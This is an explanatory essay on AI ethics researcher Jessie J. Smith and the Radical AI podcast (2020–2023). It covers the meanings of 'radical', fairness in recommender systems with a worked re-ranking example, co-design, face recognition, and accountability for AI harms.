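# Jessie J. Smith and the Radical AI podcast on AI harms, power and justice

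## Smith, the podcast and what "radical" means

Jessie J. Smith is an American researcher in AI ethics. She studies fairness in recommender systems, the software that picks which songs, videos or job adverts a person sees. She and Dylan Doyle-Burke, a former minister who had returned to university for a doctorate in religious studies, founded and hosted the Radical AI podcast, an interview show that ran from April 2020 to August 2023. In *2020 Hindsight*, an end-of-year episode, the hosts said the show grew from the premise that AI "as it is designed and deployed today, is often harmful". They built the show around harms that people were already suffering, whereas much public argument about AI concerns a future danger, that very capable systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

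AI ethics and AI safety both deal with these worries, and newcomers easily confuse them. AI ethics is the study of what AI systems do to people and society, with fairness, accountability and power among its main concerns. AI safety is work to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious or catastrophic harm. An ethicist might ask why a hiring program rejects more women than men, and who profits from selling it. A safety researcher might ask whether a model that behaved well in testing will still do so once it acts on its own.

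Plenty of cases belong to both fields. Byford and Smith (2020), in *Jessie Smith co-designing AI*, an episode of Ben Byford's Machine Ethics podcast, discussed a woman in Arizona whom a self-driving car had hit and killed. Whether the car can recognise a pedestrian is a safety question; who should answer for the death, which is what Smith wanted to know, is an ethical one. Job titles don't respect the line either. Lyke (2026), in *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety*, profiled Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, Steph Ballard, as a major figure in the company's safety work, and the worry Lyke described was capable models behaving unpredictably outside their testing environments. ("Responsible AI" and "responsible tech" are loose labels. Smith and Doyle-Burke used the second more or less interchangeably with AI ethics.)

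### Smith's route into the field

Smith finished a software engineering degree at California Polytechnic State University in 2018. She had been on her way to becoming a web developer, but in a story she says she has told "a million times", she changed her mind because of two classes she happened to have on the same day. Her first data science class was in the morning, and the only ethics course her university required of computer scientists was later in the day. One spring morning, the data science professor taught the class to build a web scraper, a program that collects information from websites without asking anyone's permission. That afternoon, the ethics professor explained why scraping could be wrong. Smith told Byford it bothered her that the 30 students from the morning class weren't there to hear it. In another podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Jess Smith on slowing down and teaching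 AI ethics*, she said her training had taught her to ask how to make things, but never why, or whether she should.

By 2019 Smith was a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder in information science, a field between computing and the social sciences. Her advisers were Robin Burke, who specializes in recommender systems, and Casey Fiesler, who works on technology ethics and education. Her dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), is about how companies can put fairness into practice in recommender systems.

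She also spent a lot of time in the industry. Her University of Colorado Boulder profile page, *Jessie J. Smith*, lists five internships: at Microsoft, in its research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics; at Spotify, where her team studied the impact of the company's algorithms; at Adobe, evaluating harm and bias; at Apple, on the robustness of machine learning; and at the Allen Institute for AI, on ethics and society. She also held a fellowship from Google. In her dissertation, she credits her internships with making her alert to the trouble practitioners have in applying theory to real systems. This background is relevant to her use of the word "radical", because she co-hosted a show about resisting harmful technology and had worked inside several of the companies that build it.

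Smith's known work since the show ended is mostly research. *Jessie Smith*, an online bibliography, lists fairness papers from 2024 and 2025 and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide meant to help people who build or use AI models diagnose and reduce possible harms. Her current job is unclear because her dissertation names no later employer and her university profile still lists her as a PhD student.

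### The podcast, 2020 to 2023

Smith and Doyle-Burke met in Barcelona in February 2020, at an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and discovered that they both lived in Colorado. In *Belief Systems and AI with Dylan Doyle-Burke* (Byford and Doyle-Burke, 2020), Doyle-Burke recalls that he complained over a beer about technology conferences where everyone on stage was, like him, a straight white man, and that Smith said she wished they could do something more radical.

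Smith's complaints had a different emphasis. In *Changemakers*, a written interview with the responsible-technology group All Tech Is Human, she and Doyle-Burke mention the sexism and ageism Smith had faced as a young woman in the industry. She also told The Good Robot that podcasts touching on ethics often came from large technology companies, and that what she heard on them was often "ethics washing", lip service that avoids the important issues.

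The pair also believed that no podcast was dedicated to voices from outside the status quo. Once they started inviting people, they found activists, academics and industry staff who had been telling these stories for years. By the end of 2020 they were saying that the project had begun out of "a certain level of ignorance". They scaled down their ambition from building a community to joining one and contributing through education.

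The first three interviews came out together on 9 April 2020, early in the pandemic. All three guests came from Colorado universities because the hosts had planned to record in person. According to the episode notes, the interviews covered robot morality, the digital surveillance of marginalised groups, and how machines register a person's gender. Within a month the guests included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre that Smith had long admired, and Ruha Benjamin, the Princeton scholar who wrote *Race After Technology*. By December the hosts counted 50 regular episodes, nearly 40,000 downloads and listeners in about 50 countries.

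They never matched that pace again. One catalogue of Radical AI lists 91 episodes, so more than half of them date from the show's first nine months. From mid-2022 they released new interviews about once a month, on subjects such as government algorithms, data privacy after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and ChatGPT.

On the Radical AI website, the hosts gave their mission as "to center radical ideas in a world transformed by technology" through accessible media. In practice this meant choosing guests, which worried them. In *Why We Do This* (2020), a six-month anniversary episode, they observed that lifting up one voice a week leaves out all the others. Smith also described a running debate with Doyle-Burke over how far hosts should show their own opinions. She preferred to hold back on most subjects, so that listeners could reach their own conclusions, but to state the show's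 values openly on racism, sexism and oppression. A guest's argument therefore can't be assumed to be Smith's own view unless she said so.

The podcast changed how Smith did research. She came from computer science and had barely known that interviewing people counted as a scientific method. Six months in, her last three research proposals used only qualitative methods she had picked up from guests. By then the hosts had earned nothing from the podcast and had spent some of their savings on it. Smith wrote in her dissertation acknowledgements that "my career is forever changed for the better because of that project".

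Radical AI ended on 9 August 2023 with a 21-minute farewell episode. In the episode notes, Doyle-Burke and Smith thank their listeners and announce that the podcast "has unfortunately reached its end", without giving a reason. Unpaid work on top of doctoral study may have been a factor, but that is a guess.

### Three meanings of one word

Smith gave her fullest account of "radical" in a conversation with Byford, which they recorded about five months after the launch and he published on 25 November 2020. She began with the word's etymology, explaining that a radical is the root of a number in mathematics, of a word in linguistics and of a plant in botany. (She called the origin Greek, but it is Latin, from *radix*, a root.) The podcast's logo illustrates this idea with a robot hand holding up a plant in its soil, with imagined roots hanging below.

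Smith said that "radical," when applied to AI, has a lot to do with "systems of power and oppression" and with getting to the root of long-standing social problems. Suppose a bank adjusts its lending program so that it turns down fewer Black applicants. That may do real good, but someone who is radical in Smith's sense would also ask why those applicants had less wealth in the first place and who decided that a program should judge them.

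Smith traced the word "radical" to the Black radical tradition, the long line of Black political thought and struggle against slavery, colonialism and racism. She said that she and Doyle-Burke, who are both white, did not want to "bastardise a word that has such historical meaning". Doyle-Burke made the same point in his own interview with Byford. So they left the definition to their guests, asking each one what "radical" meant in relation to AI and whether their own work was radical.

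The hosts continued to use "radical" in at least three senses. One is Smith's sense of going to root causes. Another is being under-represented, which comes first in the website's list of what makes people radical, a list that also includes "unheard" and "different". The third is opposing the status quo, which the website lists under radical stories. The hosts often mix these senses. Smith told Byford that the show promoted under-represented voices "as opposed to those who stick to the status quo", though someone can be both. In *Changemakers* the hosts say they chose the word because the tech sector had been "huddling too close to the safety of the status quo", then call for leaders who will dig to the root of problems. The show's blurb on Apple's podcast directory advertises "marginalized or otherwise radical voices", which makes being marginalised one way of being radical.

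A person can easily meet one of these criteria without the others, because going to root causes describes an explanation, being under-represented describes a speaker, and opposing the status quo describes a stance. Timnit Gebru, for example, was a computer scientist working on AI ethics at Google when she came on the show. She discussed critical race theory, which treats racism as built into laws and institutions, and what it implies about who gets to design AI. That is a root-cause argument, and as a Black woman she also belonged to a group under-represented in AI research. But she was hardly "unheard". Smith says Doyle-Burke screamed when Gebru replied to them on Twitter. Gebru also worked for one of the most powerful companies in the industry, which counts against her as an opponent of the status quo only if nobody can oppose an institution from inside it.

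Deep Dhillon, a technology executive and co-founder of the data firm Xyonix, came on the podcast in January 2023 to explain how ChatGPT works. The hosts' notes introduce him as someone who uses machine learning "to build smarter businesses", and nothing in that introduction fits any of the three descriptions. Being "radical" was apparently never a strict requirement for guests, and sometimes the hosts just wanted a knowledgeable person to explain the news.

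Opposition to the status quo is the loosest of the three senses of "radical". It covers both someone who wants every AI laboratory closed for fear of human extinction and someone who wants every AI regulation repealed, so it cannot distinguish the podcast's outlook from its rivals. The root-cause sense at least indicates where to look for the problem.

The guests split along similar lines. Smith and Doyle-Burke ended *2020 Hindsight* with a montage of answers to their question, without naming the speakers. A Black woman researcher said that her existence in the field felt radical "in and of itself". A sociologist of technology talked about root causes and the temptation to stop at a technical fix. She thought a radical AI would be a modest part of a larger social transformation instead of leading it. Another guest said that being radical means seeing that the status quo could be different.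 Some distrusted the word. One said that people who insist too hard that their work is radical are often wrong, and compared the term to "disruptive", which industry has overused. Others said it meant "kindness", or took it as 1980s slang for cool.

When Smith spoke to Byford, she planned to collect the guests' answers and draw "some broader definition" of "radical" from them, and in October 2020 Doyle-Burke still spoke of publishing what the two had learned. By December they had changed their minds. They said that perhaps the variety of meanings gave the idea its power, and that perhaps "we don't even want to get to a common definition". That is generous to the guests, but if each speaker may define the word afresh, it doesn't exclude anything.

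The hosts do not seem to have settled on a definition later. Their notes for a short episode on 20 April 2022, which introduced a new season, mention the show's past and future but include no definition. The answer to "What does Radical mean?" was still "We're on a mission to find out" on a version of the website that probably dates from about the time the podcast closed, since it describes Smith as a fifth-year doctoral candidate.

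## Bias, fairness and the harms Smith wants prevented

Even AI that isn't very capable can cause most of the harms that worry Smith. As an example of unfair treatment, she gave Byford a music service that stereotypes listeners by guessing their taste from the kind of person they seem to be. She was also wary of programs that predict a person's gender or sexuality. She hoped people would use AI to forecast weather, sports results and disasters, but not things that are "inherently unpredictable, like people's risk to commit a crime". She told Datacast, a data science podcast, that as an undergraduate she was the technologist on a philosophy-based research team that studied predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime.

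Smith also objects to the way platforms exploit data. She told The Good Robot that they mine their users' data, pass it to advertisers and bury the settings that would let people refuse. She wishes someone had explained this to her in ninth grade, when she joined Facebook. She was also struck to learn that Google personalises search results, which she compared to entering a library and being directed to one section without knowing that there are 20 other floors. Personalised search isn't obviously harmful, since someone looking for a plumber wants one nearby, but it bothered Smith that she hadn't known about it. She thinks good technology has to be transparent, because no technology suits everyone and people need to know what it does to decide for themselves.

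In her dissertation, Smith warns against using "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably, as people often do. Bias can be one source of unfairness, and unequal error rates and stereotyping are others. The difference matters because the remedies differ. Suppose a police force uses a program that predicts who will commit a crime. If officers have always patrolled some districts more heavily, they will have arrested more people there, so the arrest records are biased and a program trained on them will partly learn where the police go. Even with better records, the program might still have unequal error rates, flagging innocent people more often in one group than in another.

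A program with neither fault can still do terrible damage. One that infers sexuality from photographs could be equally accurate for everybody, but in a country that imprisons gay people, better accuracy would make it more dangerous. No correction to the data would help, because the problem is the program's purpose.

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who later came on Radical AI, tested gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, with one misclassifying 34.7% of them. No classifier had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These results are for old products and are a poor guide to how a current one would perform. Smith cites the audit to make the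 more general point that a system can do well for its users in aggregate while failing a racial minority.

Equal error rates would not have resolved her worry about predicting gender, though. The classifiers could only output "male" or "female", so they would have misclassified a nonbinary person however well they worked.

### Fair to the listener, fair to the musician

A company that runs a recommender system has to be fair to several parties at once. Smith's usual example is Spotify. She asked Byford what it would mean to treat musicians fairly when the service decides whose songs to recommend, what it would mean to treat listeners fairly, and what would make the system fair as a whole. Researchers call this multistakeholder fairness, and they judge it separately for each group that a system affects. They call the listeners "consumers" and the musicians "providers". The two groups' interests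 conflict because only one song can be first in a list of recommendations. If the service always chooses the song that best fits the listener's history, new artists may rarely get first place.

One possible compromise is re-ranking, which means reordering a finished list of recommendations to serve a further aim. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, proposed a method that shows how this works (Burke is one of Smith's advisers). An ordinary recommender first gives each item a relevance score, its estimate of how much the user will like it. The re-ranker then builds a new list one item at a time, and at each step it adds a bonus to any item whose provider isn't on the new list yet. In simplified form:

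score = relevance + (weight on fairness × user's tolerance), with the second part added only for providers not yet listed

The company chooses the weight. The tolerance comes from the user's past ratings and is higher for someone who has spread their interest over many providers.

In an example with invented numbers, a service has five songs to recommend, three by a star and one each by two newcomers. The weight on fairness is 0.30. One listener has a tolerance of 1, so her bonus is 0.30, and a second has a tolerance of 0.5, so his is 0.15. For simplicity, both have the same relevance scores.

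| Song | Artist | Relevance | Place before | Place after, bonus 0.30 | Place after, bonus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Star | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Star | 0.85 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | Star | 0.80 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | First newcomer | 0.72 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | Second newcomer | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The new list starts empty, so every song gets the bonus and A still ranks first. The star is now on the list, so B and C lose their bonus. For the first listener, D scores 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02 and beats B's 0.85. E then scores 0.90 and also beats B. Her list changes from A, B, C, D, E to A, D, E, B, C. For the second listener, E scores only 0.75, so his list is A, D, B, C, E.

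If the app's home screen has room for three songs, the first listener used to see one artist there and now sees three. The average relevance of those songs falls from 0.85 to 0.74. The re-ranker's designers can measure both changes, and the trade looked worthwhile in Liu and Burke's tests on film ratings. They accepted a 5% loss in ranking quality and raised the share of providers appearing in a user's list by at least 40% relative to the original share. For the most accurate recommender on one dataset, the share rose from about 45% to 65%. But they had randomly assigned the films to ten made-up providers, so the tests couldn't show how re-ranking would affect real neglected film-makers.

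Counting the artists on a list leaves out most of what a musician cares about, such as whether anyone plays the song or whether the plays earn enough to pay the rent. In this version, the bonus goes to any artist not yet on the list, so a second star would get the same help as an unknown unless the company gives some providers more weight. The relevance scores may also be unfair if they are based on years of listening in which the service mostly played the star. Smith was aware of this sort of problem when she spoke to Byford. She wanted to find out what fairness meant to the people involved and then put it into code without losing what they had told her.

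Listeners may also object. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students at a large American university, half of them in computing or related subjects. Very few had ever thought about fairness to providers. Many said it was important to them once the interviewers raised it, but the team acknowledged that the students may have been saying what the interviewers hoped to hear. The main example may have added to this pressure, because it was Kiva, a charity through which people lend small sums to borrowers who can't get ordinary credit, and students may have found it hard to say they didn't care about those borrowers.

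Several students worried about manipulation and wanted to choose between a fair list and a personalised one. The team agreed, and recommended that a service explain its fairness goal and its reasons without nudging anyone. That advice is hard to reconcile with re-ranking, which moves some items to where people are more likely to pick them. And if listeners can turn fairness off, musicians get fair treatment only from the listeners who leave it on.

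### Thirteen providers design their own measures

Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) then studied providers in *Recommend Me?*, holding four online focus groups with 13 people. Six posted art, videos or other content on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. The other seven used dating apps and counted as providers because the apps recommend their profiles to other people. Nine of the 13 were women and most were white, which the researchers named as a limitation.

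Each group had three or four members and worked through the same exercises. They described their experiences with the platforms' algorithms, recalled times when they had felt unfairly treated, and wrote fairness goals and a definition of fairness for one platform they all knew. Finally, each person invented a fairness metric and said what data it would need, which groups it would compare, and what result would count as fair. The researchers offered no definition of fairness because they wanted to hear what felt unfair to the participants.

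Most participants weren't sure how the algorithms worked, and some said this made it hard to know whether they were being treated fairly. The content creators mainly complained of too little exposure. They saw big accounts go viral with the same kind of material that small accounts posted, and some had lost posts without an explanation. One said a platform had removed videos of her dancing, fully clothed, for being "too sexual".

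The dating-app users complained of nearly the opposite, that the apps showed their profiles to the wrong people. Two participants who had ruled out men kept getting likes from men. Another received a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. A nonbinary participant suspected that the app was classifying people as men or women by their appearance in photographs, regardless of the gender they had entered. A designer who treats more exposure as fairer, as in the song example, could therefore help an illustrator but make a dating app less safe.

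Participants proposed specific metrics. One creator would call a platform fair if average exposure differed by no more than 5% between demographic groups. A dating-app user wanted the app to show his profile to at least 50 to 60% of the people he hoped to reach. Participants also saw problems with their own proposals. One asked how anybody could choose such "arbitrary numbers", and feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences once they hit the target. Another pointed out that a platform could meet its target by being so unpleasant to people in a minority that they left, "because there's no one there" to be treated unfairly.

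Some disagreements were about what is fair rather than how to measure it. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which she considered theft from artists she knew. Another member of her group, who made AI-assisted art, thought a ban would be unfair to him. People can measure how much exposure each of them gets, but someone still has to decide who is right.

The study shows that people without technical training can turn a grievance into something measurable and can see how a company might abuse the measure. It can't establish what providers in general want, because it had only 13 participants, whom the researchers found through social media and their own contacts. In her dissertation, Smith says she has not yet put metrics designed this way into practice and expects new difficulties when someone does.

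### Teaching engineers to think ahead

Metrics are usually applied after a product has been built. Smith also wants engineers to practise ethical speculation, which means thinking through a technology's possible misuse and unintended effects before building it. She told Byford that all computer scientists should learn to do this. The phrase "ethical speculation" came from the lab of her other adviser, Casey Fiesler. For example, before writing any code for a program that predicts sexuality, a student would ask who might want a list of people sorted by predicted sexuality and what they might do with it.

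The web-scraping lesson is also why Smith wants ethics taught inside ordinary computing courses. Even students who take a separate ethics course can come away seeing ethics as just a requirement to complete. In the summer of 2020 she taught an introductory programming course and put ethics and social science into every module. Students learned how to build a table of data and how companies exploit data. They wrote an algorithm for a self-driving car that had to decide whom to save, instead of coding a grocery list.

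Smith said her students learned exactly as much coding as they would have in the usual version, and that all of them loved the real-life assignments. This is her impression of her own class, and she had no comparison group. Enjoying an assignment about self-driving cars also doesn't show that a student would refuse to build something at work.

The hosts of The Good Robot contrasted the slow work of ethics with Silicon Valley's "move fast and break stuff". Smith told them her own technical training had taught her to "make all the things, break all the stuff", only faster and more efficiently. She asks students to work out for themselves whom their product will affect and whether they can accept that, rather than giving them a list of rules or telling them to be utilitarians, for example. She insists that no technology is neutral, so even someone designing buttons can't say that ethics is irrelevant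 to the job. She mentioned that some people in responsible technology would rather train a smaller number of experts in both ethics and computing than teach ethics to engineers who don't want it. Smith thinks everyone should learn at least some ethics, especially people with as much power as programmers.

Training individuals doesn't change what companies reward. An engineer may foresee that a feature will expose people's data and still have a manager with a launch date to meet. Smith was least convincing on this point when she told The Good Robot that every technology scandal of the last 20 years or so came from a lack of education. In the same interview, she said that companies build technology under "capitalistic incentives" and that some lobbyists work full time to confuse Congress about it. Those lobbyists already know what they are doing, so a lack of education doesn't explain the confusion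 they cause.

Her partial answer was that engineers who understand the harm can tell the chief executive that something has to change, or try to change it from the inside, and that users who understand it can protest. One of her least favourite arguments is "if I don't make it, somebody else will", because she thinks a refusal can sometimes stop something from being made. She seems right when the skill is rare or many people refuse together, but a single junior programmer is easy to replace.

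Her later research takes company incentives more seriously. For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 experts about how business constraints shape the way companies test for fairness. In her dissertation, Smith grants that declining to build a system is a legitimate choice, but says that for practitioners it is, more often than not, "not an option". She asks them to understand the consequences of the imperfect choices they have, pick one and take responsibility for it. This is a much more modest hope than the one she described on The Good Robot, where she said the last lesson of her course was that students have the power to make the world they want to live in.

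## Who builds AI and who decides what it does

Smith wanted technology companies to lose some of their control over AI. Discussing her hopes for AI with Byford, she spoke of "taking the power away from the Mark Zuckerbergs and the Jeff Bezoses" and letting the public decide what it wants and needs from technology. She hoped for tools that make people more creative without replacing their creativity, and more efficient without replacing their jobs. She didn't want people to end up like the humans in the film *Wall-E*, who rely on machines so heavily that, in her view, they are hardly human anymore.

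Byford said he would happily lose the pointless jobs, though he couldn't say how an economy would run without them. It is also hard to build Smith's distinction between helping and replacing workers into a tool. If a program doubles a translator's output, her agency could shorten her week, take on twice the work or sack her colleague, all without changing the program. What happens to the colleague depends on who runs the agency, so Smith's hope for better tools depends on who has power, which is also her worry.

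### Whose priorities a system carries

Smith's case for shifting power runs through her interviews and the episodes she hosted, though she never set it out as a formal argument. Technology reflects the priorities of the people who make it, and those people are few and don't resemble the population their products affect. A company can therefore improve every fairness metric it has without producing justice, because the same few people still choose the metrics and decide what to build.

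In the Radical AI Podcast's *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology* (June 2020), Deb Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, recalled talking to someone who was building a model to tell hairstyles apart. That person had given the model a single category for all Black hair. Raji was staggered that engineers had so much power over what a model could recognise, while the people it affected had no way to object.

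Ruha Benjamin gave a higher-stakes example in *Love, Challenge, and Hope*, an episode from May 2020. American health providers were using software to pick out patients likely to get sicker, so that staff could step in early. Its designers assumed that the patients who had cost the most in the past needed the most care. But the American system spends less on Black patients on average, for reasons that include doctors' biases and job-based insurance, so the software passed over many Black patients who needed help, although it kept no record of race. Benjamin calls such an outcome racist even though nobody intended it, just as she calls drug laws racist when they set harsher penalties for the drugs more common among Black people. Smith added after the interview that a designer who leaves race out of the data is making a value judgment, and often one that harms some races more than others.

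The designers could have done a lot of good by predicting illness instead of spending, and Benjamin wanted someone involved who knew enough history to question their assumption. But outsiders found the fault only because the company let researchers examine its software, and another company could have refused. Even a corrected program would have operated in a health system that spends less on Black patients.

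Timnit Gebru talked about who gets to take part in AI in *Confronting Our Reality* (June 2020). At an international AI conference in 2016, she had counted five Black people among about 5,500. Around the same time, she read an article by the news organisation ProPublica about software that predicts who will commit another crime. Some judges were using it to set bail. She saw that almost no Black people were designing algorithms, while algorithms were helping to decide who went to jail. When she told fellow graduate students about police violence, they didn't want to believe her, and she expected people like them to end up running companies and university departments.

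Gebru didn't think hiring alone would fix this. She said it isn't representation if a company wants a Black woman's face in the room but expects her to think like everyone else. Headcounts are a poor measure of what she was asking for, because a company could double its share of Black engineers and still leave every important decision with the same executives.

The makers of AI may also live on a different continent from the people it affects. In *Robot Rights?* (May 2020), Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in cognitive science in Dublin, described a technology conference in Africa where speaker after speaker praised tools from Germany, England or the United States as a way to help Africa "leapfrog" into development. Birhane objected that such tools reflect the problems and values of the societies that made them, and that importing them makes those values the standard. She called this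 a digital form of colonialism, and doubted that American chief executives worried about African women without bank accounts. She wanted outsiders to support local experts. A local bank could also build a harmful credit scorer, but Birhane wanted the people whom AI harms to hold decision-making positions too, a demand that applies to local companies as much as to foreign ones.

Birhane's interview led Smith to wonder, in the discussion afterwards, whether ethical standards could ever suit everyone and whether she was someone who could "make a call like that".

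On the Radical AI Podcast in April 2021, Kate Crawford, a scholar at the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research, extended the argument to people far from any engineering team. Her book *Atlas of AI* describes AI as an extractive industry because it depends on minerals, cheap labour and huge amounts of data. She had visited a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse where software pressured workers to pick items faster. She thought "bias" was too narrow a word and too easy for the industry to capture, since a company can collect more data, announce that it has fixed the bias and carry on. She would instead ask whether a system concentrates power in fewer hands. That question is useful, but nearly every product that sells well gives its maker some extra power, so the answer is a matter of degree.

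### Face recognition without the errors

Police face recognition can be unjust even if its error rates are equal. Suppose a city's system makes one false match in every 1,000 scans of innocent people, whatever their race. Two districts have 10,000 innocent residents each. In one month, police cameras scan everyone in the first district ten times and everyone in the second once, which produces about 100 false matches in the first and about 10 in the second. A resident of the first district is ten times as likely to have the police wrongly turn up at the door, even though the software is equally accurate for everyone.

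Even if face recognition made no false matches, the police could still use cameras to identify everyone at a protest. This was closer to Raji's main worry than errors were. She had worked on follow-ups to the 2018 audit of gender classifiers and called its findings an important "starting point", but she considered face recognition dangerous however well it worked. She told the Radical AI Podcast that a face identifies someone as surely as a fingerprint does, and that a single authority may control a database of millions of faces.

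Raji used IBM to show how the argument had changed. After the audit, the company tried to diversify its data with photographs from the website Flickr, which raised an objection about privacy. It then looked for uses of face recognition that would justify the risks, but critics weren't persuaded. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM announced that it was giving up the technology. Science Friday reported that month that Microsoft and Amazon had paused sales to the police.

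Raji wouldn't call these announcements a stunt, because they helped campaigners. But she pointed out that IBM had removed face recognition from its public developer tools the previous September, and that the business hadn't been very profitable.

Police can also use face recognition to find a murderer or a missing child. Raji thought the good uses didn't justify the danger. Someone who trusts the police and courts more than she does might accept the technology with strict warrants and public reporting. Raji herself welcomed a New York measure that would make the police disclose their surveillance tools. Error rates can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the police should have the power at all.

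In *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline* (September 2020), Smith and Doyle-Burke discussed software that could supposedly predict criminality from a photograph of someone's face. Researchers at Harrisburg University had announced it that May, claiming 80% accuracy and no racial bias, though it isn't clear what accuracy would mean in this case. The publisher Springer planned to publish their paper. The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of scholars and activists, wrote an open letter asking Springer not to, and more than 2,400 people signed it.

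A face-matching program can be right or wrong because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but there is no such fact about whether a face is criminal. Sonja Solomun and Audrey Beard, who represented the Coalition on the show, argued that research on predicting criminality from faces inherits the bias in arrest records and in convictions, which depend on how judges choose to rule. Software that scored 80% against those records would be fairly good at repeating those choices. The Coalition therefore rejected the idea that cleaner data or a fairness metric could fix the research.

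Springer agreed not to publish, but it hadn't publicly explained why by the time the guests recorded the episode. Some senior academics hesitated to sign because they thought the claims might hold in certain circumstances. Doyle-Burke said on the show that he and Smith had both signed. Her signature on a demand to stop this kind of work altogether is better evidence of her own view than anything a guest said.

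### Co-design and the missing veto

For systems that are worth building, Smith favours co-design, which means designing a system with the people it will affect. She explained it to Byford with her usual example of a music service. Researchers ask listeners and musicians what fairness means to them, then take the conflicting answers to the engineers and ask what is feasible. There is also "one businessman in the room" to remind everyone that the company has to make money. Smith found it sad that asking users what they want seems like such a strange idea.

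The businessman has a legitimate job, since a bankrupt service can't pay musicians. But he also represents the only party that can stop the plan. If the musicians want the service to recommend more new artists and the company expects to lose subscribers over it, the company can thank the musicians for their input and do nothing, which leaves them with no more power than before.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher and designer, described this problem in *What is Design Justice?*, an episode from November 2021. Design justice is both a way of analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens among groups and a community that tries to distribute them more fairly. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, gave the example of airport body scanners. An officer presses a blue button or a pink one, and the machine compares the traveller's body with a standard male or female shape. It flags Costanza-Chock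 whichever button the officer presses, which leads to a physical search.

The scanner's makers could have learned this by consulting trans travellers, but Costanza-Chock calls consultation "extractive" if a company collects people's knowledge, improves its product and keeps everything else. In a community-led process, the participants also decide who gets the credit and profit, and who controls the product afterwards. Smith's version falls between the two. She wants people to help design the system, not just test a prototype, but the steps she described to Byford included no share of the profit and no right to refuse.

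Her defenders could reply that a hearing still matters because once musicians have put a complaint on record, executives can't claim that nobody told them, and a journalist or regulator can use it. Giving everyone a veto would also cause deadlock. The two people in Smith's focus groups who disagreed about banning AI-generated art could have blocked each other.

A stronger reply is that participants can bring power with them. Costanza-Chock mentioned Utopia, a Nordic project in which unionised print workers and software designers worked out new tools for printing. Unlike thirteen strangers in an online focus group, a union can make trouble for an employer who ignores it.

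One of the hosts, apparently Smith, told Costanza-Chock that she had learned in a course on community-based design that working properly with a community could take decades. She couldn't see how to do that for technologies that affect hundreds of communities at once. Costanza-Chock answered that many designs should stay small, and that governments should invest heavily in community-led technology, since public money had already paid for much of the work behind the internet and the Covid vaccines. Gebru describes a small-scale example in the interview *Maybe These Systems Shouldn’t Exist*, where she talks about a Māori radio station that developed its own language technology.

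Public funding would help with the cost but wouldn't guarantee public control. Crawford told the Radical AI Podcast that military funding, including from the US Department of Defense, had pushed AI towards surveillance and targeting. A community would also need a say in how its government spent the money.

When Doyle-Burke asked how technology got into such a mess "beyond capitalistic greed", Costanza-Chock refused to skip over capitalism so quickly. Smith said afterwards that she was in "total agreement", because people can't find better designs without recognising what produced the present ones. Her view of the causes is close to that of design justice, but a team at Spotify would still need a way to decide what to do when the musicians and the businessman disagree.

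### Inside the companies and outside them

Smith has tried both working inside companies and putting pressure on them from outside. She signed the Coalition's letter while she was training for research that companies could use, and she interned at several of the largest companies. An intern can learn why a fairness proposal stalls but has little authority to revive it. Smith said she was "working on it" when Byford said they might need inside information to see how co-design would work at YouTube.

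Gebru had much more authority at Google. In her Radical AI interview, she said her team had become a refuge for people about to leave the industry. Her manager protected her when others told him to shut her up. Getting him to that point had been exhausting, and one ally at Google had set up monthly meetings to educate him. She had nearly quit many times. Gebru thought campaigners should focus on people at his level and above, because "if the leaders don't change, it does not matter what you're doing".

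Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, six months after that episode came out. According to the journalist Julia Angwin, Google fired her after a controversy over a paper she had written about AI and after she had raised issues of discrimination at work. Google described it as a resignation. Gebru spent part of the following week at workshops at NeurIPS, the largest annual AI research conference, and soon afterwards told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the support she found there had been "therapeutic". Google declined to comment on the interview. She later founded a research institute, DAIR.

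Her departure fits her own warning about leaders. A sympathetic manager can protect a team only as far as his superiors allow. The work inside Google wasn't necessarily wasted, since she had kept people in the field who were about to leave.

Some evidence suggests that outside pressure works, at least on the companies it targets. Raji said that when she and her colleagues repeated the 2018 audit, companies that hadn't been in the original had made no improvements. She expected "nothing" from corporate self-regulation and wanted laws that covered the whole industry. Benjamin said on the podcast that the group Stop LAPD Spying had campaigned for years against predictive policing in Los Angeles. The police had just ended the programme, and she credited the local organisers, though she warned that it would probably return in another form. But outsiders often need help from inside. The researchers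 who exposed the health software were able to only because somebody at the company agreed to give them access.

### Who answers for harm

Smith also co-hosted Sci-Fi IRL, a podcast about technology ethics in science fiction. The question of who is responsible when a technology hurts someone kept coming up on the show. She told Byford that the possible answers included the company, the coder, the designer, the manager, the user who "signed their life away" by accepting the terms, and nobody at all. She said "We're figuring it out" when Byford asked for the answer.

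The self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona shows why she hesitated. Smith believed the blame had ended up with the distracted person behind the wheel. Byford thought that person had almost been set up to fail, because the car drove itself until it suddenly needed help.

Smith also speculated about machines that keep teaching themselves. In theory, she said, such a machine should answer for the harm it does, but nobody can send an AI to jail. Birhane gave a good reason to resist even the theory when she argued on the podcast that no machine is autonomous, because people label its data and keep it running, often for very low pay. Granting rights to robots would therefore extend the rights of the companies that make them and help those companies escape their responsibilities. Blaming a robot for harm would also help its maker escape responsibility.

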